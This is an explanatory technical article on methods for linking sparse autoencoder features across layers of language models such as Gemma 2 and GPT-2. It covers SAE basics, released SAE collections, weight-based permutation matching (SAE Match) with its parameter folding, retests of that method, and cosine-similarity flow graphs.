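# Methods for tracing sparse autoencoder features across the layers of a language model

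## Features, layers and what a link between them can mean

At each layer, a language model such as GPT-2 or Gemma represents text as long lists of numbers that people cannot interpret directly. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small extra network that researchers train on the numbers at one place in the model. It breaks them into features, which are units that are each active on a small share of text and often have a recognisable subject, such as surnames or apologies. SAEs trained at layers 11 and 12 yield two separate sets of features, or dictionaries, with nothing to connect them. Tracing features across layers means finding which feature in one layer corresponds to, or helps to produce, which feature in another. Without these links, a dictionary shows what information is present at one point in the model, but not how the model computed it.

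The question of how features in different layers are linked arose as soon as people trained SAEs on more than one layer. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) studied a one-layer transformer, which has no next layer to link to. In February 2024 Joseph Bloom published SAEs for every layer of GPT-2 small. The accompanying post, *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*, suggested finding redundant features in nearby layers as a project for newcomers. The task proved harder than that, and *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) still lists matching persistent features across adjacent layers as an open problem.

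### The residual stream and where SAEs sit on it

A model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector: 768 numbers in GPT-2 small, 2,304 in Google's Gemma 2 2B. The vector then passes through a stack of layers (12 and 26 respectively), each with two blocks. The attention block brings in information from earlier tokens. The MLP block, a small feed-forward network, works on each token separately. Neither block replaces the vector. Each one reads it, computes something, and adds the result back, so the state after layer $l$ is

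$$x^{(l)} = x^{(l-1)} + a^{(l)} + m^{(l)},$$

where $a$ is the attention output and $m$ the MLP output. This running sum is the residual stream, an idea that a course page of the Bau Lab traces to Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021).

Tracing is plausible only because each block adds its output to the residual stream. What an early layer adds stays in the sum until a later block cancels it, so one direction can carry the same information through many layers. According to *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), any single block usually supplies only a small fraction of the stream.

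Researchers usually train SAEs at three sites in each layer: the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream. The exact site matters when comparing vectors. The Gemma Scope attention SAEs sit before the last linear step of the attention block, where the vector has 2,048 numbers. Similarity is not defined between a 2,048-number vector and a 2,304-number one, so Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) had to train their own attention SAEs for *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*.

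### How a sparse autoencoder works

Given an activation vector $x$ of $n$ numbers, an SAE with $M$ features computes

$$f = \sigma(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f + b_{dec}.$$

$M$ is much larger than $n$. Bloom's dictionaries, for example, have 24,576 features for a vector of 768 numbers. The vector $f$ holds one activation per feature, and nearly all of them are zero on any given token. The decoder rebuilds $x$ as a weighted sum of the active features' directions. The reconstruction error, $x - \hat{x}$, is the part of $x$ that the decoder fails to rebuild.

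Every feature has two vectors. Its encoder vector $e_i$, a row of $W_{enc}$, is the direction the feature reads from $x$. The dot product of $e_i$ with $x$, plus a bias, gives the pre-activation, which determines whether and how strongly the feature activates. Its decoder vector $d_i$, a column of $W_{dec}$, is the direction the feature adds to the reconstruction. Some early SAEs used the same vector for both, as in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), which tied the weights so that the encoder was the transpose of the decoder. Lieberum and colleagues initialize the encoder this way but then let the two sets of weights change independently. The two vectors can end up different because the encoder vector must also avoid activating the feature in response to others that point in similar directions, while the decoder vector only has to get the feature's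 contribution right. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes an "encoder view" of a feature (which inputs activate it) from a "decoder view" (where its direction lies relative to others).

Training minimises a reconstruction loss plus a sparsity penalty:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S(f).$$

The earliest SAEs took $S$ to be the L1 norm, the sum of the activations, and $\sigma$ to be ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. L1 penalises the size of activations as well as their number, which makes them too small. TopK SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the $K$ largest activations on each token. JumpReLU SAEs give each feature its own threshold $\theta_i$, pass the pre-activation through unchanged if it exceeds the threshold, and output zero otherwise. Their penalty is the number of active features, which has no useful gradient, so training uses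 an approximate one.

A toy case in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) shows why a threshold above zero helps. Suppose that when a feature is absent, interference from other features spreads its readings around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and that when it is present, its readings are spread around 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5. A ReLU with no bias lets through half of the absent cases. A threshold of 1 lets through about 16% of them and loses about 2% of the cases where the feature is present. A ReLU with a bias of −1 would let through the same cases, but it would also subtract 1 from each of their readings.

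TopK affects tracing because whether a feature is active depends on the strength of the other features. A feature can be inactive on a token merely because others are stronger, and switching one feature off can make another active. He and colleagues therefore convert their TopK SAEs after training to a fixed threshold, chosen so that $K$ features are active on average.

The average number of active features per token, called L0, is the usual measure of a dictionary's sparsity. In Bloom's GPT-2 dictionaries, L0 rises from 12 at layer 0 to 71 at layer 9, then falls to 59 at layer 11, while explained variance (the share of the activations' variance that the reconstruction captures) drops from 99% to 93%. Part of the rise in L0 comes from the training setup. Bloom used the same L1 coefficient at every layer, but activations grow with depth, so the pressure towards sparsity weakened in later layers.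 Differences between dictionaries at neighbouring layers can therefore come from how the dictionaries were trained rather than from the model.

### Why the numbering does not carry over

Feature 4,012 in the layer-11 dictionary has no particular relation to feature 4,012 in the layer-12 dictionary. If the features of an SAE are reordered, with each feature's encoder vector, decoder vector, bias and threshold moved together, the reconstruction and the loss stay exactly the same. Training therefore doesn't favor any order, and the final order depends on the random starting weights. Since researchers train each layer's SAE separately, as the Qwen Team describes in *Qwen-Scope* (2026), each layer gets its own arbitrary order. According to *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, this separate training makes it hard to study how information flows between layers. In *Mechanistic Permutability*,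 Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024) paired features by number anyway and found large differences between the paired weights at every step through Gemma 2.

A correct renumbering may not exist, because a concept can first appear at layer 12, or one feature at layer 11 can split into two narrower ones at layer 12. Even two SAEs trained on the same layer from different random starts learn slightly different features.

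### Four claims, one pair of features

People who draw a link between two features may be making any of four claims. *Sameness* is the claim that the features stand for the same thing, and *co-activation* that they tend to be active on the same tokens. *Direct contribution* is the amount the earlier feature adds to the later one's input along one path, with everything else held fixed. *Causal effect* is the change in the later feature when someone alters the earlier one and runs the model again. Five kinds of evidence bear on these claims, at very different costs. For an earlier feature A and a later feature B:

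| Evidence | What researchers compute | Claim it bears on | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of weights | Closeness of $d_A$ and $d_B$, or of the encoder vectors | Sameness | Trained weights only |
| Joint activation | How often, or how strongly, A and B are active together | Co-activation | Many tokens of text |
| Product of weights | $d_A \cdot e_B$, the virtual weight | Direct contribution, per unit of A's activation | Trained weights only |
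| Attribution | A's activation times the virtual weight, or a gradient-based score | Direct contribution on one input; with gradients, an estimate of causal effect | One run, plus a backward pass for gradients |
| Intervention | Change in B after altering A | Causal effect | A further run for each alteration |

In a hypothetical example, feature A is in the residual stream after layer 11 and feature B is in the residual stream after layer 12. Anyone browsing the texts that activate them would label both "surnames".

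The decoder vectors of features A and B have a cosine similarity of 0.9, where 1 means the same direction. Two random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity within a few hundredths of zero, so chance does not explain the match, and it is good evidence that A and B are the same feature. But cosine similarity compares only directions, and A is active on all surnames while B is active mostly on surnames that follow a given name. Whether they count as the same feature depends on how much difference one is willing to tolerate, which cosine similarity does not determine.

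Suppose that in a million tokens of text, A is active on 10,000, B on 8,000, and both on 7,200. If the two were independent, they would both be active on about 80 tokens, so chance doesn't explain the overlap. But a layer-12 feature for capitalised words would be active on nearly all of A's 10,000 tokens, and so would overlap with A more than B does, even though it doesn't mean "surname" and may receive nothing from A. That feature and A could both be responding to something earlier in the model.

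For direct contribution, expand B's pre-activation on the token "Curie" in "Marie Curie won". The stream after layer 12 is the stream after layer 11 plus two block outputs, and the layer-11 SAE splits the older part into features and a reconstruction error $\varepsilon$:

$$e_B \cdot x^{(12)} + b_B = \sum_i f_i\,(d_i \cdot e_B) + (b_{dec} + \varepsilon)\cdot e_B + (a^{(12)} + m^{(12)})\cdot e_B + b_B.$$

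A's term in the sum is its direct contribution along the residual stream. If A has an activation of 6, the virtual weight is 0.5 and the total is 5, then A contributes 3 of the 5. A feature for given names or capital letters can also have a sizeable term, so a large contribution does not imply that two features represent the same concept. In practice, people do use one as a proxy for the other. To avoid picking the same concept twice when initialising their multi-layer dictionaries, McDougall and colleagues marked later features as redundant using the dot product of the earlier decoder vector and the later encoder vector. This is a sensible screen, because the next encoder should pick up a feature that persists, but the dot product is itself a virtual weight.

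Measuring a causal effect requires an experiment, usually an ablation, which removes a feature's contribution to see what changes. Here that means subtracting $6\,d_A$ from the stream after layer 11, leaving the other features and the reconstruction error in place, and running layer 12 again. B loses the 3 units that A contributed directly and falls to 2. But the attention and MLP blocks also read the altered stream, so their outputs can change too. Suppose B's threshold is 1. If the MLP had been reinforcing the surname signal and now writes 1.5 less of it, B drops to 0.5, which is below the threshold, and its activation becomes 0. If the MLP compensates and writes 1 more, B stays active at 3. A's direct contribution is 3 in both cases, but B's activation falls by 5 in the first and by 2 in the second.

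Laptev and colleagues test whether a later feature depends on an earlier one by removing an active predecessor, and count a success if the later feature turns off. A success is strong evidence that the later feature depended on the predecessor for that input. A failure is weaker evidence that it didn't, since another feature may have supplied the same information.

Virtual weights and decoder similarities are common evidence for links between features largely because they take less compute than ablation. Two dictionaries of 16,384 features form about 268 million pairs, and a single matrix product gives the virtual weight or the decoder similarity for every pair. Ablation takes a separate model run for each feature and each input.

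### The open collections

Few groups can afford to train an SAE for every layer of a model, so most linking studies use SAEs that others have released.

| Collection | Model and layers | Sites | Activation function |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small residual SAEs (February 2024) | GPT-2 small, all 12 | Residual stream | ReLU |
| Gemma Scope (August 2024) | Gemma 2 2B and 9B, all; 27B, three layers | All three | JumpReLU |
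| Llama Scope (October 2024) | Llama-3.1-8B, all 32 | All three | TopK, converted to JumpReLU |
| Gemma Scope 2 (December 2025) | Gemma 3, five sizes from 270M to 27B, all | All three | JumpReLU |
| Qwen-Scope (May 2026) | Seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, all | Residual stream | TopK, $K$ of 50 or 100 |

Gemma Scope has had the most influence on the work described here. Balagansky and colleagues and Laptev and colleagues both built their main experiments on it. It contains more than 400 SAEs and over 30 million features, though Lieberum and colleagues warn that many of the features probably overlap. Llama Scope contains 256 dictionaries, a quarter of which are transcoders, networks that predict an MLP block's output from its input.

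The successor, Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), covers newer models, has versions tuned for chat models, and adds dictionaries that span several layers. The team reports in *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* that it has deprioritised fundamental research on tools like SAEs. Chinese groups have been taking up this work. Besides Qwen-Scope, *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes SAEs at all three sites for the instruction-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and 4B, with the weights promised for later.

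Layer numbers are not directly comparable across the collections in the table. Bloom's SAEs read the stream before each block, according to the *0-RES-JB* page on Neuronpedia, a website for browsing features. Gemma Scope reads it after each block, so "layer 6" in Bloom's collection corresponds to "layer 5" in Gemma Scope. Qwen-Scope counts its layers from 1 and Gemma Scope from 0.

These SAE releases also exclude different tokens. According to *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), both Gemma Scope releases and Llama Scope exclude start, end and padding tokens, whereas Qwen-Scope filters out activations with very large norms, above an unspecified cut-off. In that paper's test of a layer-7 Qwen-Scope SAE for Qwen3-8B without filtering, the unexplained variance was 102% of the total, slightly worse than always predicting the mean activation. Anyone who measures joint activation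 or runs ablations with these SAEs has to apply the right exclusions first.

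## One-to-one matching by weights: SAE Match

Because the order of features in each dictionary is arbitrary, the simplest way to link two dictionaries is to renumber one until it lines up with the other. Balagansky and colleagues proposed a method for doing this, SAE Match, in an October 2024 paper that appeared at ICLR 2025. It uses only trained weights and needs no text. In their conference slides, they hypothesize that most features stay the same in the residual stream from layer to layer, and that the same feature has the same vector at each layer, but the order of the features is shuffled. The evidence that two linked features are the same is that their weights are close together.

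### Finding the best permutation

A permutation $\pi$ gives each feature $i$ of layer A exactly one partner $\pi(i)$ in layer B and uses every feature of layer B once. In its simplest form, SAE Match looks for the permutation with the smallest total squared distance between the partners' decoder vectors:

$$\min_{\pi}\sum_i \lVert d^A_i - d^B_{\pi(i)}\rVert^2 .$$

Expanding the square gives

$$\sum_i \lVert d^A_i\rVert^2 + \sum_j \lVert d^B_j\rVert^2 - 2\sum_i d^A_i\cdot d^B_{\pi(i)} .$$

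The first two sums are the same for every permutation because each vector appears once in any pairing. Minimising the total distance is therefore the same as maximising the total dot product between partners. If all the vectors have length 1, the total dot product equals the total cosine similarity.

This can give a different answer from matching each feature to its nearest neighbour. Suppose each dictionary has three features, with decoder vectors of length 1 and these cosine similarities:

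| | B1, personal names | B2, job titles | B3, years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1, surnames | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| A2, given names | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| A3, dates | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The nearest neighbour of both A1 and A2 is B1, so nearest-neighbour matching pairs both with B1 and leaves B2 unmatched. A permutation must give them different partners. Pairing A1 with B1 and A2 with B2 gives a total of 0.9 + 0.3 + 0.6 = 1.8. Pairing A1 with B2 and A2 with B1 gives 0.7 + 0.8 + 0.6 = 2.1, and the other four permutations reach 1.3 at most. The best permutation separates the closest pair in the table because A1 also matches B2 fairly well, while A2 matches it poorly. If the model has merged surnames and given names into one feature at the later layer, nearest-neighbour matching was right and the link from surnames to job titles is an artefact of the one-to-one rule.

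This is a linear assignment problem, which means picking one entry from each row and each column of a table so that the total is as large as possible. With 16,384 features in each dictionary, the number of permutations has about 62,000 digits, so trying them all is impossible. But the Hungarian algorithm finds the best one in polynomial time, as *Model Merging* (2026) notes in its account of the same problem for neurons. The full version of SAE Match also counts the distances between encoder vectors and between biases. This doesn't make the problem any harder, because each possible pair still has a single value.

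Balagansky and colleagues took this formulation from work on merging neural networks. In *Git Re-Basin*, Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022) average the weights of two networks trained separately on the same kind of task. The order of a network's hidden units is arbitrary, like that of an SAE's features, so two networks can learn similar units in different orders, and a plain average would mix unrelated ones. Ainsworth and colleagues therefore permute the units of one network to match the other before averaging. They found that matching by weights worked about as well as matching by activations and was orders of magnitude faster, which is a precedent for matching SAE features without data. In a deep network, the best permutation at one layer depends on those at neighbouring layers, and they prove that finding the best set of permutations is NP-hard (no efficient algorithm is known) when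 there are more than two weight matrices. An SAE has only two, the encoder and the decoder, with one set of features between them, so a single assignment solves the problem exactly.

The analogy is imperfect because two layers of one model may not share the same features, whereas two networks trained for the same task have a reason to contain the same units. Ainsworth and colleagues could rely on a symmetry of their networks, but SAE Match depends on the empirical claim that features persist from one layer to the next.

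### Folding the thresholds into the weights

Gemma Scope's JumpReLU SAEs have a threshold $\theta_i$ for each feature, but their decoder vectors all have similar lengths, so the distance between two of them contains no information about how strongly the features activate. Balagansky and colleagues noticed that the average threshold grows with depth, as does the length of the activation vectors. They therefore used the threshold as a measure of scale, in a step they call parameter folding:

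$$e'_i = \frac{e_i}{\theta_i},\qquad b'_i=\frac{b_i}{\theta_i},\qquad d'_i=\theta_i\,d_i,\qquad \theta'_i=1 .$$

(Their printed formula puts the thresholds on the wrong side of the encoder matrix. The version here divides each feature's encoder vector by its own threshold, as the method requires.)

Folding leaves the SAE's output unchanged. The pre-activation $z_i$ becomes $z_i/\theta_i$, which is above 1 exactly when $z_i$ is above $\theta_i$, so the same features are active. Each activation shrinks by a factor of $\theta_i$ and each decoder vector grows by the same factor, so the feature's contribution to the reconstruction stays the same:

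$$\frac{f_i}{\theta_i}\,(\theta_i d_i) = f_i d_i .$$

For example, a feature with a threshold of 4 and a pre-activation of 10 contributes $10\,d_i$ before folding. After folding, its activation is 2.5 and its decoder vector is $4\,d_i$, so it still contributes $10\,d_i$. The folded decoder vector is what the feature adds to the reconstruction when it is barely active.

Folding changes the distances between decoder vectors. For example, suppose two earlier features, A1 and A2, have thresholds of 2 and 6, and two later ones, B1 and B2, have thresholds of 6 and 2. All four decoder vectors have length 1 before folding. The squared distance between an A vector and a B vector is $2 - 2\cos$ before folding and $\theta_A^2+\theta_B^2-2\,\theta_A\theta_B\cos$ afterwards.

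| Pair | Cosine similarity | Squared distance, unfolded | Squared distance, folded |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 and B1 | 0.96 | 0.08 | 16.96 |
| A2 and B2 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 20.80 |
| A1 and B2 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 1.60 |
| A2 and B1 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 14.40 |

Without folding, the best permutation pairs A1 with B1 and A2 with B2, for a total of 0.48, compared with 0.80 for the opposite pairing. With folding, the total for that permutation is 37.76 and the total for the opposite one is 16.00, so the best permutation now pairs A1 with B2 and A2 with B1. Folding favours pairs with similar thresholds, even when their directions match less well.

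Balagansky and colleagues justify folding by the growth of activations from layer to layer, but uniform growth can't change a permutation based on decoder vectors. If every threshold were 2 in the earlier layer and 3 in the later one, folding would multiply every dot product by 6, and the best permutation would stay the same. Folding can change a decoder-based permutation only if thresholds differ within a layer. When the matching also uses encoder vectors, Balagansky and colleagues report that folding makes encoder distances smaller and decoder distances larger, which gives the decoder more weight in the total. Since encoder vectors alone match features poorly, some of the benefit of folding may come from this change in weight.

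Part of Balagansky and colleagues' evidence for folding is circular. They computed permutations with and without folding, measured both in folded weights, and found a smaller distance with folding. But matching with folding minimises that same distance, so the result was almost guaranteed. The better evidence is that folding also raised two scores that the matching doesn't optimise. A language model rated more of the pairs as similar in meaning, and the two features in a pair were more often active together, which they measure with a Matching Score.

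### Following a feature over several layers

Permutations between neighbouring layers can be chained. If feature 5 at layer 10 goes with feature 17 at layer 11, and feature 17 goes with feature 3 at layer 12, then feature 5 goes with feature 3. In matrix form,

$$P^{(A\to C)} \approx P^{(B\to C)}\,P^{(A\to B)} .$$

Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers, so chaining 25 assignments between adjacent layers is enough to link all 325 pairs of layers. Chaining also gives each feature a path through the model, which directly matching two distant layers doesn't.

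However, errors build up over successive steps. After one wrong match, the path follows a different feature, and nothing later corrects the error. If each step were right 80% of the time, independently of the others, only about a third of the paths would still be right after five steps. Because a chain of permutations is itself a permutation, every path also runs to the last layer, even if the feature it started from disappeared much earlier.

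### The experiments on Gemma 2

Balagansky and colleagues tested the method on Gemma 2 2B, using Gemma Scope residual-stream SAEs with about 16,000 features each. They chose the SAEs that have feature descriptions on Neuronpedia, which GPT-4o wrote. For most of the meaning tests, they asked GPT-4o mini whether the descriptions of two matched features were about the same thing. The possible verdicts were DIFFERENT, MAYBE and SAME, scored 1, 2 and 3. Each experiment used about 1,600 verdicts, from 100 paths across 16 layers. Using the larger GPT-4o as the judge gave similar results.

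Between layers 19 and 20, matched features with small distances had similar meanings. In examples from Balagansky and colleagues, a feature for "proper nouns, particularly names" is matched with one for names of individuals, and a feature for sports players and their statistics is matched with one for players' performance. Pairs with large distances made less sense. One matches a feature for organisations and research institutions with one for installation processes. The plotted decoder distances run up to about 0.01 for layers 11 and 12, 0.04 for layers 19 and 20, and 0.1 for layers 23 and 24, because the folded weights grow with depth. Discarding bad pairs therefore requires a separate cut-off for each pair of layers.

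Almost no pairs in the early layers got the verdict SAME, and the number began to rise only after layer 10. To see how long features last, Balagansky and colleagues started from layers 10, 12 and 20 and compared each feature with its partners in all later layers. Similarity fell gradually and remained noticeable for about five layers. Chained permutations did about as well as direct ones over short distances, especially late in the model, but did worse over longer ones.

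The five-layer figure comes from an average score, which makes it hard to interpret. An average of 2 could mean that the judge was unsure about every pair, or that half the features had kept their meaning and half had lost it.

Between layers 19 and 20, matching by decoder vectors alone gave about the same Matching Score as using all the weights, while matching by encoder vectors alone did badly. The paper leaves the reason to future work. One likely cause is that encoder vectors also adapt to the other features in their own dictionary, so two features with the same decoder direction can have quite different encoder vectors.

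The test on a second model, Llama 3.1 8B, was smaller, with curves for loss and explained variance at each layer and four example paths from layer 10 to layer 28. It shows that the procedure runs on another model, but adds little evidence about whether the matched features have the same meaning.

### Why the early layers fail

Uneven sparsity is the main one of two explanations that Balagansky and colleagues offer for the poor results before layer 10. The dictionaries at layers 0 to 4 have L0 values of 102, 108, 141, 59 and 125. If 141 features are active per token in one dictionary and only 59 in the next, many of the 141 can't have an active partner. When they chose SAEs with more similar L0 values, the permutations explained clearly more of the variance in the early layers.

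But uneven sparsity explains only some of the failure. In the paper's list of SAEs, L0 stays between 68 and 83 from layer 5 to layer 24, yet SAME verdicts remained rare until about layer 10. Also, the improvement from choosing different SAEs was measured by explained variance, rather than by the verdicts that had revealed the problem.

Another explanation is that early features may be polysemantic, meaning that each responds to several unrelated things, so a short description fits them badly. The matches could then be better than the verdicts suggest. The Matching Score gives this some support, since it was low in the early layers but not zero. But matching also did worse there in the layer-skipping test described below, which uses no descriptions, so bad descriptions can't be the whole cause either. A third possibility is that the hypothesis is wrong for early layers and the model really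 does change its features quickly there.

### How far to trust the descriptions

The verdicts depend on two language models. One describes each feature in a phrase, and the other compares two phrases without access to the texts that activate the features. The second model can, for example, judge "surnames" and "surnames after a given name" to be the same feature if both descriptions mention only surnames, or reject a correct match because one description is poor.

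Some independent evidence supports using descriptions. *Position* (2025), a paper on the consistency of SAE features, matched features from separately trained SAEs with the Hungarian algorithm and sorted the pairs into five groups by cosine similarity. On average, pairs with closer vectors also had more similar automatic descriptions. One low-similarity pair, for example, matched a feature for mathematical symbols in LaTeX with a feature for Go and Rust code. However, this is only weak evidence about finer distinctions.

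Cao, Do and Thai (2026) provide the most direct retest of SAE Match in *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*, where they use it as a baseline for their own method. They sampled 100 feature pairs for each combination of layers, had a language model describe each feature from the tokens that activate it, and counted the pairs that the model judged similar. Their version of SAE Match compares decoder vectors by distance. The table gives its share of similar pairs for direct matching and for chains of neighbouring layers.

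| Model and SAE site | Layers | Direct | Chained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, residual stream | 5 to 6 | 55.6% | – |
| GPT-2, residual stream | 5 to 11 | 22.2% | 6.8% |
| GPT-2, residual stream | 0 to 11 | 10.0% | 6.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B, MLP output | 12 to 13 | 17.2% | – |
| Gemma 2 2B, MLP output | 12 to 25 | 6.6% | 11.2% |
| Gemma 2 2B, MLP output | 0 to 25 | 8.0% | 5.2% |

The GPT-2 figures are the fairer test, because the residual stream is where features should persist. In GPT-2, just over half of the matches between neighbouring layers held up, and chaining matches over six layers did much worse than matching directly. An MLP block writes new information at each layer instead of carrying a running sum, so there is less reason to expect SAE Match to work on the Gemma 2 SAEs in this test. Cosine similarity also did better than SAE Match in most of the direct comparisons.

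Cao and colleagues ran one test that doesn't rely on descriptions. They took features that respond to sums of two single-digit numbers and plotted each one's activation for all 100 combinations of digits. A feature for "the first number is 5" shows up as a single active row. Volunteers compared the plots without knowing which method had produced each match, and they ranked the new method well above the others, including SAE Match. The test compared features within a single layer, so it doesn't measure matching across layers, but it does show that features with close decoder vectors can differ in ways that a description like "addition" would also hide.

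### Skipping a layer

Balagansky and colleagues also tested their permutations by using them to replace a layer. If the features stay the same from layer $t$ to layer $t+1$, it should be possible to compute the features at layer $t$, renumber them, and decode them with the next layer's SAE, without running the layer in between:

$$f^{(t)} = \sigma\big(W^{(t)}_{enc}x^{(t)}+b^{(t)}_{enc}\big),\qquad \hat f^{(t+1)}=P\,f^{(t)},\qquad \hat x^{(t+1)}=W^{(t+1)}_{dec}\hat f^{(t+1)}+b^{(t+1)}_{dec}.$$

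They call this encode-permute-decode. They measured how much it raised the model's loss (its error in predicting the next token) and how much of the variance in the true layer-$t+1$ activations it explained. (Their printed formula for explained variance omits the "one minus", so it gives the unexplained share.) They tested it on 100 samples each from OpenWebText, WikiText and a collection of code. From layer 10 on, skipping a layer degraded performance only slightly. The loss rose least on OpenWebText, and on code, quality dropped at the last layer.

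The baselines make this evidence weaker than it sounds. The most informative baseline uses no matching. It encodes and decodes the activation at layer $t$ with that layer's own SAE, then uses the result as if it were the activation at layer $t+1$. Folded matching explained less variance than this baseline in the early layers and eventually equalled it in the later layers. In a separate experiment on layers 20 and 21, encode-permute-decode also raised the loss more than the baseline did.

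The hypothesis predicts a tie, so a tie doesn't count against it. If the two dictionaries held the same decoder vectors in a different order, renumbering the features and decoding them with the other dictionary would give the same result as the layer's own decoder, apart from the bias. A random permutation would do far worse, so the test does show that matched decoder vectors are close, but the assignment is chosen to make them close. The good result in later layers mostly reflects how little one layer changes the residual stream, which the baseline shows without linking any features.

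A related experiment has a similar problem. Balagansky and colleagues replaced a feature's decoder vector with that of its match in the later layer only if the distance between the pair was below a chosen threshold. Explained variance was higher when the pairs were closer, which they take as evidence that distance reflects meaning. But replacing a vector with a very similar one is bound to change the reconstruction only slightly, whatever the two features mean.

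The retest by Cao and colleagues suggests that explained variance is a poor measure of match quality. For GPT-2 layers 5 and 6, SAE Match found similar partners for 55.6% of features, compared with 8.6% for a baseline that picks partners by attribution. Yet when they substituted the matched features into the reconstruction, the explained variance was nearly the same, at 0.9867 for SAE Match and 0.9863 for the baseline.

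The experiment on layers 20 and 21 compared five SAEs of different sparsity at each layer. The explained variance of encode-permute-decode peaked at an L0 of about 70, while the baselines had no such peak. With too few active features, the SAE reconstructs the activation badly. Balagansky and colleagues suggest that with more than about 100, it becomes harder to match them all, and the wrongly matched ones push the reconstruction in the wrong direction. The SAE with the best reconstruction may therefore not be the best choice for matching features.

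### Features with no single partner

The most basic limit is the one-to-one rule. Balagansky and colleagues concede that some features clearly don't match this way, and they chose the rule as a first step. If a feature splits in two at the next layer, it can be matched to only one of its successors, and the other must be matched to an unrelated feature. If two features merge, only one of them can be matched to the result. Features that disappear or appear for the first time still get partners. The method therefore always produces a complete list of pairs, and only the distances between paired features can indicate which pairs are forced.

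It is less clear how often the one-to-one rule changes the result. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) compared it with nearest-neighbour matching on SAEs trained from different random starts. The two methods found nearly the same set of matched features, with an overlap of 0.978 (1 is identical). This suggests that either rule will correctly match a feature that has a clear counterpart. But those SAEs were trained on similar activations, where splits and merges between layers don't arise, so the rule may matter more across layers.

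Other methods relax the one-to-one rule. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) uses optimal transport, which divides each feature's share of the total activation among several features in the other dictionary, so a feature that splits can have two partners. Laptev and colleagues, who include two of the three SAE Match authors, chose a simpler main method. They match each feature to its nearest neighbour by cosine similarity, which lets several features share a partner. They also tested permutations.

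## Flow graphs from cosine similarity

SAE Match links only residual-stream dictionaries, so a match can't show whether a layer passed a feature on or created it. In February 2025, Laptev and colleagues published a method that tries to distinguish these cases. They compare each residual-stream feature with features from three possible sources: the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream one layer earlier. Repeating this layer by layer produces what they call a flow graph, which records a feature's likely ancestors through the model.

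### The scores and what they suggest

Let $d$ be the decoder vector of a feature in the residual stream after layer $L$, scaled to length 1. For each possible source $P$, the score is the highest cosine similarity between $d$ and any decoder vector in that source's dictionary:

$$s^{(P)}=\max_k\; d\cdot d^{(P)}_k,\qquad P\in\{R, A, M\}.$$

$R$ is the residual stream after layer $L-1$, and $A$ and $M$ are the attention and MLP outputs of layer $L$. The feature with the highest similarity is the predecessor at that source. Laptev and colleagues interpret the scores as follows.

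| $s^{(R)}$ | $s^{(M)}$ and $s^{(A)}$ | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| High | Both low | Translated: the feature was already in the stream and carried over |
| High | At least one high | Processed: a block changed or reinforced an existing feature |
| Low | At least one high | Newborn: a block created the feature |
| Low | Both low | Unexplained by cosine similarity |

The cosine similarity that counts as high or low differs from layer to layer, and the paper gives no general rule for setting the cut-offs. The best of 16,384 random directions in a 2,304-dimensional space would have a cosine similarity of about 0.08 with a given vector, so a score of 0.3 is far above chance. However, two vectors with a similarity of 0.3 still point in mostly different directions.

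An MLP predecessor shows where a feature's direction entered the residual stream, but not which inputs led the MLP to write it. An MLP's output need not resemble its input, so MLP features have no ancestors in a flow graph built from cosine similarity.

### Letting features share a predecessor

The general form of the method keeps the $k$ best matches for each feature. For two sites $X$ and $Y$, with decoder vectors as the columns of $D_X$ and $D_Y$, the links are

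$$T^{(X\to Y)}=\mathbb{1}_{x>0}\big(\mathrm{top}_k(D_X^{\top}D_Y)\big).$$

The product contains every cosine similarity. The top-$k$ step sets all but the $k$ largest to zero, and the indicator turns those that remain into ones. Laptev and colleagues mostly use $k=1$. This lets features share a partner or have none, whereas SAE Match forces them into one-to-one pairs.

The method searches backwards, from a feature to its predecessors, to find where features come from. The direction affects which links it can find. In the surname example used for SAE Match, it would link the later features for personal names and for job titles to the earlier surname feature, with similarities of 0.9 and 0.7. The earlier feature for given names, which has a similarity of 0.8 with personal names, would be left unmatched. Backward matching can thus represent one feature splitting into two, but with $k=1$ it misses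 one parent whenever two features merge. Setting $k=2$ would recover the second parent, but would also give every other feature a second parent.

An appendix tests whether dropping the one-to-one rule helps. Laptev and colleagues repeat the encode-permute-decode procedure from SAE Match on the residual-stream SAEs after layers 14 and 15 of Gemma 2 2B, but with a general linear map $T$ in place of the permutation. They point out that this works like a transcoder from one layer to the next, since it predicts a later activation from an earlier one through sparse features. They then compare ways of choosing $T$ by explained variance, which they report in plots:

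- Plain cosine matching, where $T$ contains only zeros and ones and $k=1$, did best.
- A map that kept the two largest products of folded decoder vectors as weights did worse than that, but better than the permutation baseline.
- Folding the thresholds into the weights helped when applying a map, because it matched the scale of activations at the two layers. It made almost no difference to which permutation they found, except when the matching included encoder biases.

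The success of the zero-or-one map is a little surprising, because the weighted map should have a lower error for a single feature. Suppose a feature has an activation of 10 and its decoder vector has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its partner's. Passing on the full 10 gives a squared error of 40, while multiplying by the similarity and passing on 8 gives 36. The zero-or-one map's success must come from how the features combine, or from the scale of the activations at the two layers.

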